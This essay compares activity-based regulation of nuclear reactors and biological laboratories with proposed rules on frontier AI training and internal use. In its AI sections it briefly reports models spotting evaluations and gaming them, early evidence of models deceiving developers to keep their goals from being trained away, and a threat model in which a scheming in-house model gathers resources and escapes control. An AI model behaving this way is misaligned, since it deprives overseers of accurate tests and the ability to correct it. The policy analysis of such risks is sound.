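# Laws on hazardous research and production as precedents for rules on AI training and internal use

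## Two ways to regulate a hazard: by activity and by use

Governments regulate dangerous technologies in two main ways. A use-based rule applies when someone sells a product or puts it to a particular use. An activity-based rule applies when someone carries out a hazardous activity, regardless of how the result is later used. Reactor licensing, laboratory containment, chemical plant safety rules and the review of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous are all activity-based. Researchers and legislators now draw on these regimes when they propose rules for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

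Car safety law is a typical use-based rule. A manufacturer must make sure that a car meets safety standards before selling it, but those standards mostly don't apply to a prototype on a private test track. Regulating at the point of sale makes sense because cars hurt people on public roads, and few cars get there without being sold. A laboratory that grows a dangerous pathogen may never sell anything, but a leak could still infect people in the next town. A rule triggered by a sale might never apply to it, so containment law regulates the activity and requires suitable rooms, equipment and trained staff before work with the pathogen begins.

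Most AI law so far regulates by use, as car law does. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared American and European rules for frontier AI and traced their gaps to assumptions that lawmakers took from product regulation: that a company first develops a product and then deploys it, that the risk comes from outside users, and that legal duties begin when the product enters the market. Interest in regulating by activity was already present in 2024, when Arbel, Tokson and Lin wrote in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that policymakers were moving towards rules on AI as a technology as well as on its particular applications.

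### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. It gains its abilities through training rather than hand-written instructions. The developer shows it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides a model's life cycle into stages that overlap in practice.

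In pre-training, the first stage, the developer gathers and filters a vast amount of text, images and other data, and the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

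Post-training then prepares the base model for the tasks it will perform. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training process rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others. In mathematics and programming, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. Developers also build agents, which are models connected through software to tools, such as a web browser or a computer interface, so that they can pursue a goal over many steps. A developer can train a model for this by running reinforcement learning with the tools connected, so that the model takes actions during training as well as producing text.

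The term "training run" covers all of this computation, including both pre-training and later adaptation. The later part has grown. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cited industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 percent of a model's training computation by mid-2025, while the older view put it at roughly 1 percent.

Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability may escape notice. Any rule that relies on these tests would have the same weakness.

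Internal use means a developer's use of its own model for real tasks, whether or not customers ever get it. It can begin long before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house six months before the public did. Developers use models internally to write software and, increasingly, to help design the next model.

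In-house models may also run with fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper describe staff working with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They also say an internal system can receive powers that no customer's copy gets, such as write access to experimental code and the ability to start training runs or call on other AI systems. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence about the permissions that internal models hold, and they reasoned largely from incentives: wider access makes a model more useful to the company and also harder to oversee.

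Last, the developer may release the model by offering access through a website or a programming interface, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

### Harm before there is a customer

During pre-training, a model does not yet act on anything outside the data centre, and the more immediate danger is theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example in which the harm does not depend on a released product: a developer fails to secure a powerful algorithm, and a foreign adversary steals it and then builds powerful models of its own.

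Reinforcement learning with tools adds a different danger because the model takes actions. If the barriers around the training environment have a gap, an action can reach somebody else's computer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that dangerous properties in a model, if they arise, will probably arise during training, when developers have the most difficulty measuring them. Their evidence was thin. Some early experiments suggested that a model might deceive its developers to keep them from training away its initial goals, but researchers disagreed about whether those experiments predicted behaviour outside the laboratory.

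Internal use can lead to loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. Stix and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A company puts a model to work on AI research without knowing that the model is "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The work gives the model computing power and access to the company's code, and perhaps a role in training its successor or checking that successor for safety. The model writes code faster than people can review it, and over time it gathers resources and influence that nobody meant to give it.

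How likely this is remains disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, uses "loss of control" only for cases with no clear path to regaining control. It judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to cause such cases but were improving in the relevant areas. Incidents inside AI developers in 2026 have since made milder forms of loss of control less hypothetical.

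A rule that takes effect on sale covers none of this, since nobody has sold anything. A rule on particular uses could cover some of it, such as a developer setting its own model to trade on financial markets, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. But legislators would have to foresee and list each hazardous internal use, and the rule would still not cover training, which is not a use. Waiting for release does not solve the problem either, because any dangerous disposition is already in the weights by then, and customers, who may themselves be harmed by it, have little means of detecting it.

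The regulator also loses its usual sources of information. A product on the market generates user complaints, press coverage and independent research. Kwon and Casper point out that a model kept inside a company generates none of these, so the authorities learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

California and New York statutes from 2025 begin to address the gap by mentioning internal use, but they leave key terms undefined. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use. In October 2026, Toh (2026) was still arguing in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

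Use-based rules still have merits. An article in Lawfare, an online legal publication, notes that they intervene as close as possible to the harm and that many harmful uses of AI, such as criminal impersonation, are already illegal. They also leave researchers free to experiment, whereas an activity-based rule burdens work that may never hurt anybody. But use-based rules can also be burdensome. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it could have applied to a small firm that posted a job advertisement on social media. By contrast, perhaps five to ten American companies develop frontier AI, so a rule on that activity could be strict and still leave nearly everyone else unaffected.

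### Six features of an activity-based regime

Six features make it possible to compare reactor licensing and pathogen containment with each other and with proposals for AI, even though the written rules for reactors and pathogens look very different.

1. The trigger is the fact that brings an activity under the rule. It may be a listed organism or a quantity of a chemical. For AI the usual candidate is a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan would look at the company instead, and they offer as an illustration any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Either way, the operator has to be able to tell in advance whether the rule applies.

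2. Prior permission means that the operator may not start until a named person or body agrees. Some regimes add hold points, stages at which work must stop until permission to continue arrives. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI step by step, includes a "Training Authorization" that the regulator would grant before a training run. It would specify the model, the timeline and the expected growth in capability, and it would include verification of the agreed safety and security measures.

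3. Safeguards graded by hazard become stricter as the danger rises. The standard example is the biosafety level, one of four graded sets of laboratory practices, equipment and building features.

4. Inspection gives an outsider the right to come in and look. Kwon and Casper contrast AI companies with American nuclear facilities, where federal inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

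5. Change control settles which changes to an approved activity need fresh approval. It matters little for a product that stays as it was when it left the factory. A medicine, Ball and Ramakrishnan note, does not normally become riskier after shipment because of something its maker does, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. In-house AI is closer to the bank. Staff can keep retraining a model and connecting it to other systems, with no numbered versions to mark where one model ends and the next begins.

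6. Incident reporting obliges the operator to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. It needs a power to stop behind it, so that somebody who receives the report can halt the work.

The features depend on one another. Inspectors cannot visit a site that the trigger does not cover, and a permit is meaningless if the operator can freely change the activity afterward. A regime with only some of the six features may still be useful. For instance, registration without prior permission at least lets the authorities know who is doing what.

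### What makes a precedent good

A precedent here is an earlier regime that people cite in support of a new one. Unlike a court ruling, which may bind later courts, it is not binding, and its force depends on how similar the two cases are.

The nuclear comparison has the largest literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. Critics point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private actors do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that the comparison keeps much of its value despite these differences, because it supplies concepts for describing strategic problems, provides examples of approaches that failed, and makes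 ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Copying a policy directly, however, does require close similarity.

Applying reactor or laboratory rules to AI training would copy them directly, so the test should be strict. A good precedent should share the reason for the rule as well as its form. Laboratory containment exists because the work itself can release something that spreads irreversibly to people who had no part in it. Laboratory rules are a strong precedent if a training run or an in-house agent could do the same, but a poor one if the danger lies only in what customers do with the finished model, even if the licences and inspections would transfer easily. Stix and colleagues chose their comparisons on a similar basis. From a longer list that included experimental aircraft, new drugs and reactor research, they gave most attention to biological agents, new chemical substances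 and new pesticides, because those most resemble AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

*Certified Safe* shows that an existing regulation can be a useful model for the form of a new rule without providing the reason for it. The proposal is based mainly on the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying a type of aircraft, a well-developed example of staged approval. But that process is chiefly meant to protect people once the finished aircraft is flying, so it offers little reason to control training itself. The proposal gives separate reasons for starting early, including preventing theft and noncompliance.

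If a country has for decades required permission for work that yields no product, and its inspectors have checked that work, it is hard to argue there that such a rule is unlawful in principle or that no agency could administer it. But even a well-matched precedent does not show that the rule suits AI. For the rule to suit AI, someone must be able to tell a hazardous training run from a harmless one before it starts, and the developer must be able to contain a system that is useful largely because it has access to other systems.

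## Nuclear reactors from 1954: a licence before construction

Since 1954, American law has required a federal licence for a civilian reactor, whether or not it sells electricity. People who call for a nuclear-style regulator for AI usually have this regime in mind. It also has a long record of accidents and costs.

A reactor splits uranium atoms in a controlled chain reaction, which produces heat. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments left in the fuel keep giving off heat, so the fuel still needs cooling. If the cooling fails, the fuel overheats and may melt, which engineers call core damage. Radioactive material can then reach the surrounding area if the containment building, a thick shell of steel and concrete, fails too. A leak endangers the neighbours whether or not the reactor has customers, so research reactors also pose this hazard, although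 small ones hold far less radioactive material.

### From state monopoly to licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body that took over the wartime bomb programme. The Act made the government the owner of nearly every facility able to produce fissionable material in quantity, and private companies could not own power reactors.

Congress replaced this monopoly with a licensing system in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 101 makes it unlawful to manufacture, acquire, possess, use, import or export a reactor without a licence. The requirement applies to the reactor itself, so nobody has to predict what the owner will do with it. The section sets no minimum size, so a university that wants a small reactor for training students also needs a licence.

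Research reactors are regulated more lightly. Section 104 directs the regulator to impose only the minimum regulation that protects the public and national security while permitting "widespread and diverse research and development". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the AEC's licensing work, and its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) explains that a power reactor needs a hearing before it gets a construction permit, even if nobody objects. Among research reactors, only "testing facilities", generally the more powerful ones, need such a hearing.

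The research category, meant for experiments, also came to cover a whole industry. A commercial licence originally required a formal finding that the type of reactor had "practical value", and the AEC never made one. Until Congress changed the Act in 1970, the AEC therefore licensed privately owned power stations as research and development, though it still reviewed their safety.

The 1954 Act made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. This dual role became hard to defend in 1972 and 1973, when long hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed doubts among the AEC's own safety experts. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the agency. Licensing and inspection went to the NRC, which opened in January 1975, while research and promotion went to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy.

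### The steps of a Part 50 licence

The basic licensing rule is Part 50 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the AEC issued in 1956, according to the NRC (2026). It requires permission before construction and again before operation.

A company first applies for a construction permit. Its preliminary safety analysis report describes the site and the design, and analyses accidents that the plant must withstand, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. NRC engineers review the report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, gives its own opinion, and the NRC holds the hearing. The design doesn't have to be complete yet. The NRC may leave a safety question open if the applicant has a research programme to settle it before construction ends, and if there is reasonable assurance that the finished plant can run at that site without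 undue risk. This is tolerable because a half-built reactor holds no fuel, so an error found during construction costs money but doesn't expose anyone to radiation.

To get an operating licence, the company submits a final safety analysis report on the plant as built. It may not load fuel until the NRC grants the licence, so it needs approval just before the hazard begins. Since 1989, companies have also been able to seek a combined licence for construction and operation under Part 52, which settles most questions early. The NRC must still confirm before fuel loading that the builder has met the agreed criteria.

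The operating licence includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how staff run the plant. For instance, they set maximum pressures and temperatures and limit how long the plant may run with an emergency pump out of service. If the repair takes longer than that, the operators must shut the plant down.

A plant also changes over a life of 40 years or more, as parts wear out and better ones appear. Section 50.59 settles which changes need the NRC's approval. The owner may go ahead alone unless the change alters the technical specifications or fails any of eight tests:

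- Four tests ask whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already in the safety analysis, in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of either.
- Two ask whether the change could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result.
- One protects the design limits of the barriers that hold radioactive material in, such as the metal cladding around the fuel.
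- One covers departures from the calculation methods behind the safety analysis.

Replacing a worn pump with an equivalent one would normally pass the tests. A change from two separate analogue controls to digital ones that run the same software might fail, because a single programming error could then disable both. The owner applies the tests itself, keeps a written record for inspectors and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. The system works only because the owner can compare each change with an existing, detailed safety analysis.

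Operators must notify the NRC within one hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of various less serious events. For many events, they also submit a written report within 60 days. The NRC began posting its own resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s, and there are usually two per plant, according to Nilsen's CNN article *Trump has undermined the agency* (2026). Other inspectors visit during the year to check equipment, security and emergency plans. The NRC can also order a plant to shut down, as it did in March 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

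The system has had serious failures too. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking boric acid had corroded through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's resident inspectors had worked at the site while the damage grew.

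### Estimating the chance of an accident

Early licensing regulators checked whether a plant could survive a fixed list of accidents, but paid little attention to how likely each one was. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates these likelihoods using two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as the loss of outside electricity. It branches at each safety system, with one branch for success and another for failure, and some of the paths end in core damage. A fault tree supplies the probability of failure at each branch. It begins with the failure of one system and works back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The frequency of a path is then:

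*frequency of the path = frequency of the starting event × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

Each *p* is the probability that one system fails, given the failures before it. The plant's core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage.

A hypothetical plant loses outside power once in 20 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, and each fails to start once in 50 attempts. If the failures are independent, both generators fail together once in 2,500 attempts. If staff then fail to restore power in time in one case out of five, this path leads to core damage once in 250,000 years (1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/5). But if one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both machines, such as contaminated fuel, the double failure becomes almost six times as likely, and the frequency of core damage rises to about once in 43,000 years. The result depends heavily on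 the share of failures with a common cause, which is hard to measure because double failures are rare.

The NRC published the first full assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed two plants and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from falling meteorites.

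After heavy criticism of the study, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group endorsed event trees and fault trees and recommended that the NRC use them more. It could not determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Data on component failures were sparse, and the group found weaknesses in how the study treated common-cause failures and human behaviour. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

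Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and Nilsen describes the health effects on the surrounding area as very minor. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the *Reactor Safety Study* had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident therefore improved PRA's reputation, although one accident could not confirm the study's numbers.

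In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that state how much risk is acceptable. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk of death from all other accidents. A similar goal limits the risk of fatal cancer to 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC later settled on a simpler benchmark, a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The goals guide its decisions but are not conditions of a licence. By 1986, American regulators had licensed reactors for 30 years without stating an acceptable level of risk, so a permit system can evidently start without one.

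### One in 10,000 across the American fleet

The United States has around 95 reactors. If each has a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected number of accidents across the fleet is 95/10,000, or 0.0095, per year, which is about one every 105 years. Over 40 years the fleet accumulates 3,800 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−3,800/10,000), or roughly 32 percent.

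The American record is consistent with this benchmark but too short to test it well. Nilsen puts the average age of the operating plants at about 42 years, which amounts to some 4,000 reactor-years, and closed plants add several hundred more. The benchmark implies an average of a little under 0.5 core-damage accidents over that time. There has been one at a large power reactor, at Three Mile Island.

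In *How Safe Is Nuclear Power?* (2016), Rose and Sweeting counted past core melts worldwide and calculated a rate of one per 3,704 reactor-years, nearly three times the benchmark rate. They also found little or no sign that the industry had learned from earlier accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used.

| Source of the rate | Core-damage rate per reactor-year | Expected interval for 95 reactors | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
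|---|---|---|---|
| *Reactor Safety Study* | 1 in 20,000 | 211 years | 17% |
| NRC benchmark | 1 in 10,000 | 105 years | 32% |
| Rose and Sweeting | 1 in 3,704 | 39 years | 64% |

The last row probably overstates the danger in the United States, because it applies to American plants a worldwide average that includes Chernobyl, whose Soviet-designed reactor became unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment building. But a historical count has an advantage over a fault tree, because it includes accidents nobody thought to model. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami flooded emergency generators at several reactors at once, and the plant was inadequately protected against this common cause of failure.

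In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) estimated the rate of nuclear accidents costing more than $20 million at about 0.003 per reactor-year. They found that the rate had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. But the two costliest events, Chernobyl and Fukushima, together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 combined. A fall in the number of accidents therefore doesn't guarantee a fall in losses, and the average past loss is a poor guide to the next one.

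Despite these weaknesses, PRA can draw on decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail, while attempts to estimate AI risk still lack comparable data.

### The cost record

Critics argue that licensing nearly ended reactor construction in the United States. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and the NRC then authorised no new ones for more than 30 years.

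*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares the overnight costs, which exclude interest paid during construction, of 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. It concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. American costs fell at first, rose steeply from the late 1960s and went on rising after Three Mile Island. Costs rose much less in most of the other countries, and in South Korea they fell. South Korea also licenses its reactors, so a licence requirement alone can't explain the American trend. Three Mile Island can't be the whole explanation either, because the steep rise began about ten years before the accident.

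Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected in a reply in the same journal that overnight costs leave out much of what buyers pay, and that the early demonstration reactors in the data were misleading. The first objection matters a good deal here because overnight costs exclude interest, and the owner pays more interest if a slow review or a change of rules delays a plant.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, combined five decades of American data with a model that traced costs to particular components and activities. Later plants of a standard design cost more than the first, the opposite of what happens in most manufacturing. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from the standard reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more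 than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

Regulation contributes to soft costs too. Nuclear plants need so many supervisors and engineers partly because the rules require inspection and documentation, and a rule that changes during construction can force workers to redo finished work. But utilities also faced rising interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand after 1973 than they had expected, and many had little experience with such large projects. None of these studies could compare the same reactors in the same country under lighter rules, so the share of the cost caused by regulation remains uncertain.

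### The rewriting of 2024 to 2026

Congress and the White House have largely sided with the critics. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires a "wholesale revision" of the agency's rules. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), the order sets a limit of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals. If the NRC misses a deadline, it can recover less of its cost in fees.

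The NRC adopted Part 53, an optional licensing route, in March 2026. Part 50 was written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to request exemptions. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that Part 53 drops Part 50's general design criteria. Applicants instead assess how their own design could fail and propose measures of risk for the NRC to accept. Some fixed limits remain, including a maximum dose of 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the plant's exclusion area in a design-basis accident. Probabilistic risk assessment is central to Part 53, whereas it was largely complementary under the older rules (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

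Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026) describes what the applicant must now build as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe in a specific setting. The applicant must also keep the risk analysis up to date and control changes for the life of the plant. This approach suits a field where designs vary and regulators cannot foresee them all. But it also relies more on the kind of estimate whose uncertainty the Lewis group thought was understated, often for designs with little operating experience.

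The NRC also changed its hearings. Since a 1971 court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, its rules had required specific environmental findings at the mandatory hearing. In April 2026 the NRC concluded that the law requires the hearing but not the findings, and removed the requirement for them. The hearing can now take place earlier, without delaying the licence. Under new rules from November, contested hearings, in which opponents challenge an application, will start while NRC staff are still reviewing the application. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports a target of about a year for most cases. The NRC had also proposed limits on representation by people who aren't lawyers, but National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that it dropped this proposal. The Vanguard USA's *NRC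 Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that, under another November rule, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will no longer regularly review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, unless serious objections stop the rule before February 2027.

In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a cut of roughly 38 percent in routine inspection. A commissioner's vote sheet put routine inspection at about 2,000 hours per site each year, so the cut would leave about 1,240. The NRC will keep its resident inspectors. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports a 50 percent reduction in security inspection. The NRC will also hand over the mock attacks that test a plant's guards. By 2028 plant owners will run these drills while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves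 overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told staff that the agency's argument is that plants have mature programmes for security, radiation protection and emergencies, and that inspectors now find little wrong with them. But inspectors may find little wrong because owners behave well when they expect to be inspected. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

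In October 2026 the NRC finalised its rule on designs that the energy or defence department has already authorised. These departments can approve certain research, demonstration and military reactors without an NRC licence. Under the rule, a commercial applicant may cite such an authorisation as evidence that the design can perform its safety functions. The applicant must show how the earlier work satisfies the NRC's requirements and address any differences in design, site, hazards or safety assumptions.

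The rule could spare companies from repeating expensive tests. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that it would weaken civilian oversight, since some of the departments' data may be classified and their tolerance for risk may differ. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports. When senators asked at an earlier hearing how the agency would check the departments' data, its chairman, Ho Nieh, gave no direct answer, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The rule partly reverses the 1974 separation of regulation from promotion, because some of the regulator's evidence will come from a department that also promotes reactors.

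A broader NRC proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let a company begin building before it has a licence, under conditions, once the NRC has formally accepted its application for review. It would also let owners use numerical risk estimates to show that a change passes the "more than minimal increase" tests in section 50.59. The NRC expects the proposal to save itself and the industry a net $1.86 billion.

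Licensing has already become faster. The NRC (2026) lists a licence renewal that took less than 12 months and the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that favours the reforms, reports that a small modular reactor of another new design received its construction permit in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. The pace may not last. EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the agency had met its goals while handling roughly one application at a time. He also said the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59.

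Other critics worry more about the regulator's independence. The White House budget office can now review and approve reactor safety rules. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that the country no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. She pointed to Fukushima, where officials had let the plant's owner largely police itself. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, warns that nuclear power could lose its current broad support if public confidence falls.

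In September 2026 two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, asked the NRC whether it had assessed the combined effect of changing 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), also asked what would cause the agency to restore a requirement it had removed. Accidents are too rare for accident statistics to provide a timely answer. If the reforms doubled the core-damage frequency from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 per reactor per year, the fleet would still average only one accident about every 53 years. The NRC would have to detect the change through smaller events and inspection findings, and it has just cut inspection hours.

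## Biological laboratories from 1974: containment levels and registration

Unlike American reactor regulation, which began with an Act of Congress, the rules for genetic engineering began with scientists who postponed some of their own experiments before anyone had been harmed. Their guidelines, combined with older practice from work on infectious diseases, grew into the biosafety levels that laboratories in many countries now use. Most American laboratories apply these levels without needing a federal licence. But for a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins, federal law requires registration even just to store them.

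### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Other biologists warned him that an escaped strain might carry the virus's tumour-causing genes into people, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had found an easy way to move genes into bacteria, so the same worry applied to many more laboratories.

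In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, and its signatories acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated a danger. Researchers nevertheless appear to have respected the pause. It covered only some experiments, and few laboratories had mastered the technique.

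About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments were too dangerous for the containment then available. They largely left aside biological weapons and wider ethical questions. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) traces modern laboratory safety to an earlier Asilomar conference, in 1973, which identified dangers such as sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth.

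The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The NIH Guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed facility. Biological containment meant using a host organism that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. It ran from EK1, for the standard laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12, to EK3.

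For a host to qualify as EK2, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA under natural conditions. If an accident released a million such cells, the expected number of survivors with the new DNA would be at most 0.01. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built the first strain to qualify. It needed nutrients that it could not find in the gut, and bile killed it. An EK3 host had to pass further tests in animals or people.

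Laboratories could partly substitute biological containment for physical containment, and vice versa. For example, to clone random fragments of primate DNA, they needed either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host. A weakened host also gave some protection against human error, because it would still be weak if a technician dropped the flask.

### Cambridge and the relaxation of the rules

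The NIH could impose its guidelines only on institutions that took its money. Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further after Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory there. In July 1976 the city council asked for a temporary halt to P3 and P4 work and appointed a review board of residents, nearly all without scientific training. The board heard both sides for several months and recommended that the research go ahead with extra safeguards.

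In February 1977 the Cambridge city council passed an ordinance that made the NIH Guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private companies, and set up a local committee to oversee recombinant DNA work. Congress considered several similar national bills but passed none. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so a binding local rule evidently does not always drive an industry away.

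Meanwhile, evidence was growing that the original fears were exaggerated. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen, partly because it colonises the human gut poorly. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin led a test of the danger that had worried Berg's critics. Their team put DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice became infected rarely or not at all, although the natural virus infected them easily.

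The NIH lowered many containment requirements from January 1979 and exempted most routine K-12 work over the next few years. It could do this quickly because the rules were agency guidelines rather than a statute. It also had experimental evidence, because Rowe and Martin could create the feared organism inside a P4 laboratory and measure what it did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cannot test its assumptions in the same way, since that would mean deliberately melting down reactors.

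### From an organism to a biosafety level

The current scale of four biosafety levels comes from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual that the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first published in 1984. Its sixth edition appeared in 2020. Anthropic, an AI developer, later modelled its "AI safety levels" on the biosafety levels.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main requirements |
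|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy adults, such as *E. coli* K-12 | Hand washing, protective clothing, no eating and no pipetting by mouth |
| BSL-2 | Cause moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, specific training, and a biosafety cabinet with filtered airflow for work that produces splashes or fine droplets |
| BSL-3 | Can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | All open work inside cabinets, two sets of self-closing doors, inward airflow, medical surveillance of staff |
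| BSL-4 | Often fatal and without an established treatment, such as Marburg virus | An isolated zone, air-supplied suits or gas-tight cabinets, filtered exhaust air, decontaminated waste, a shower on leaving |

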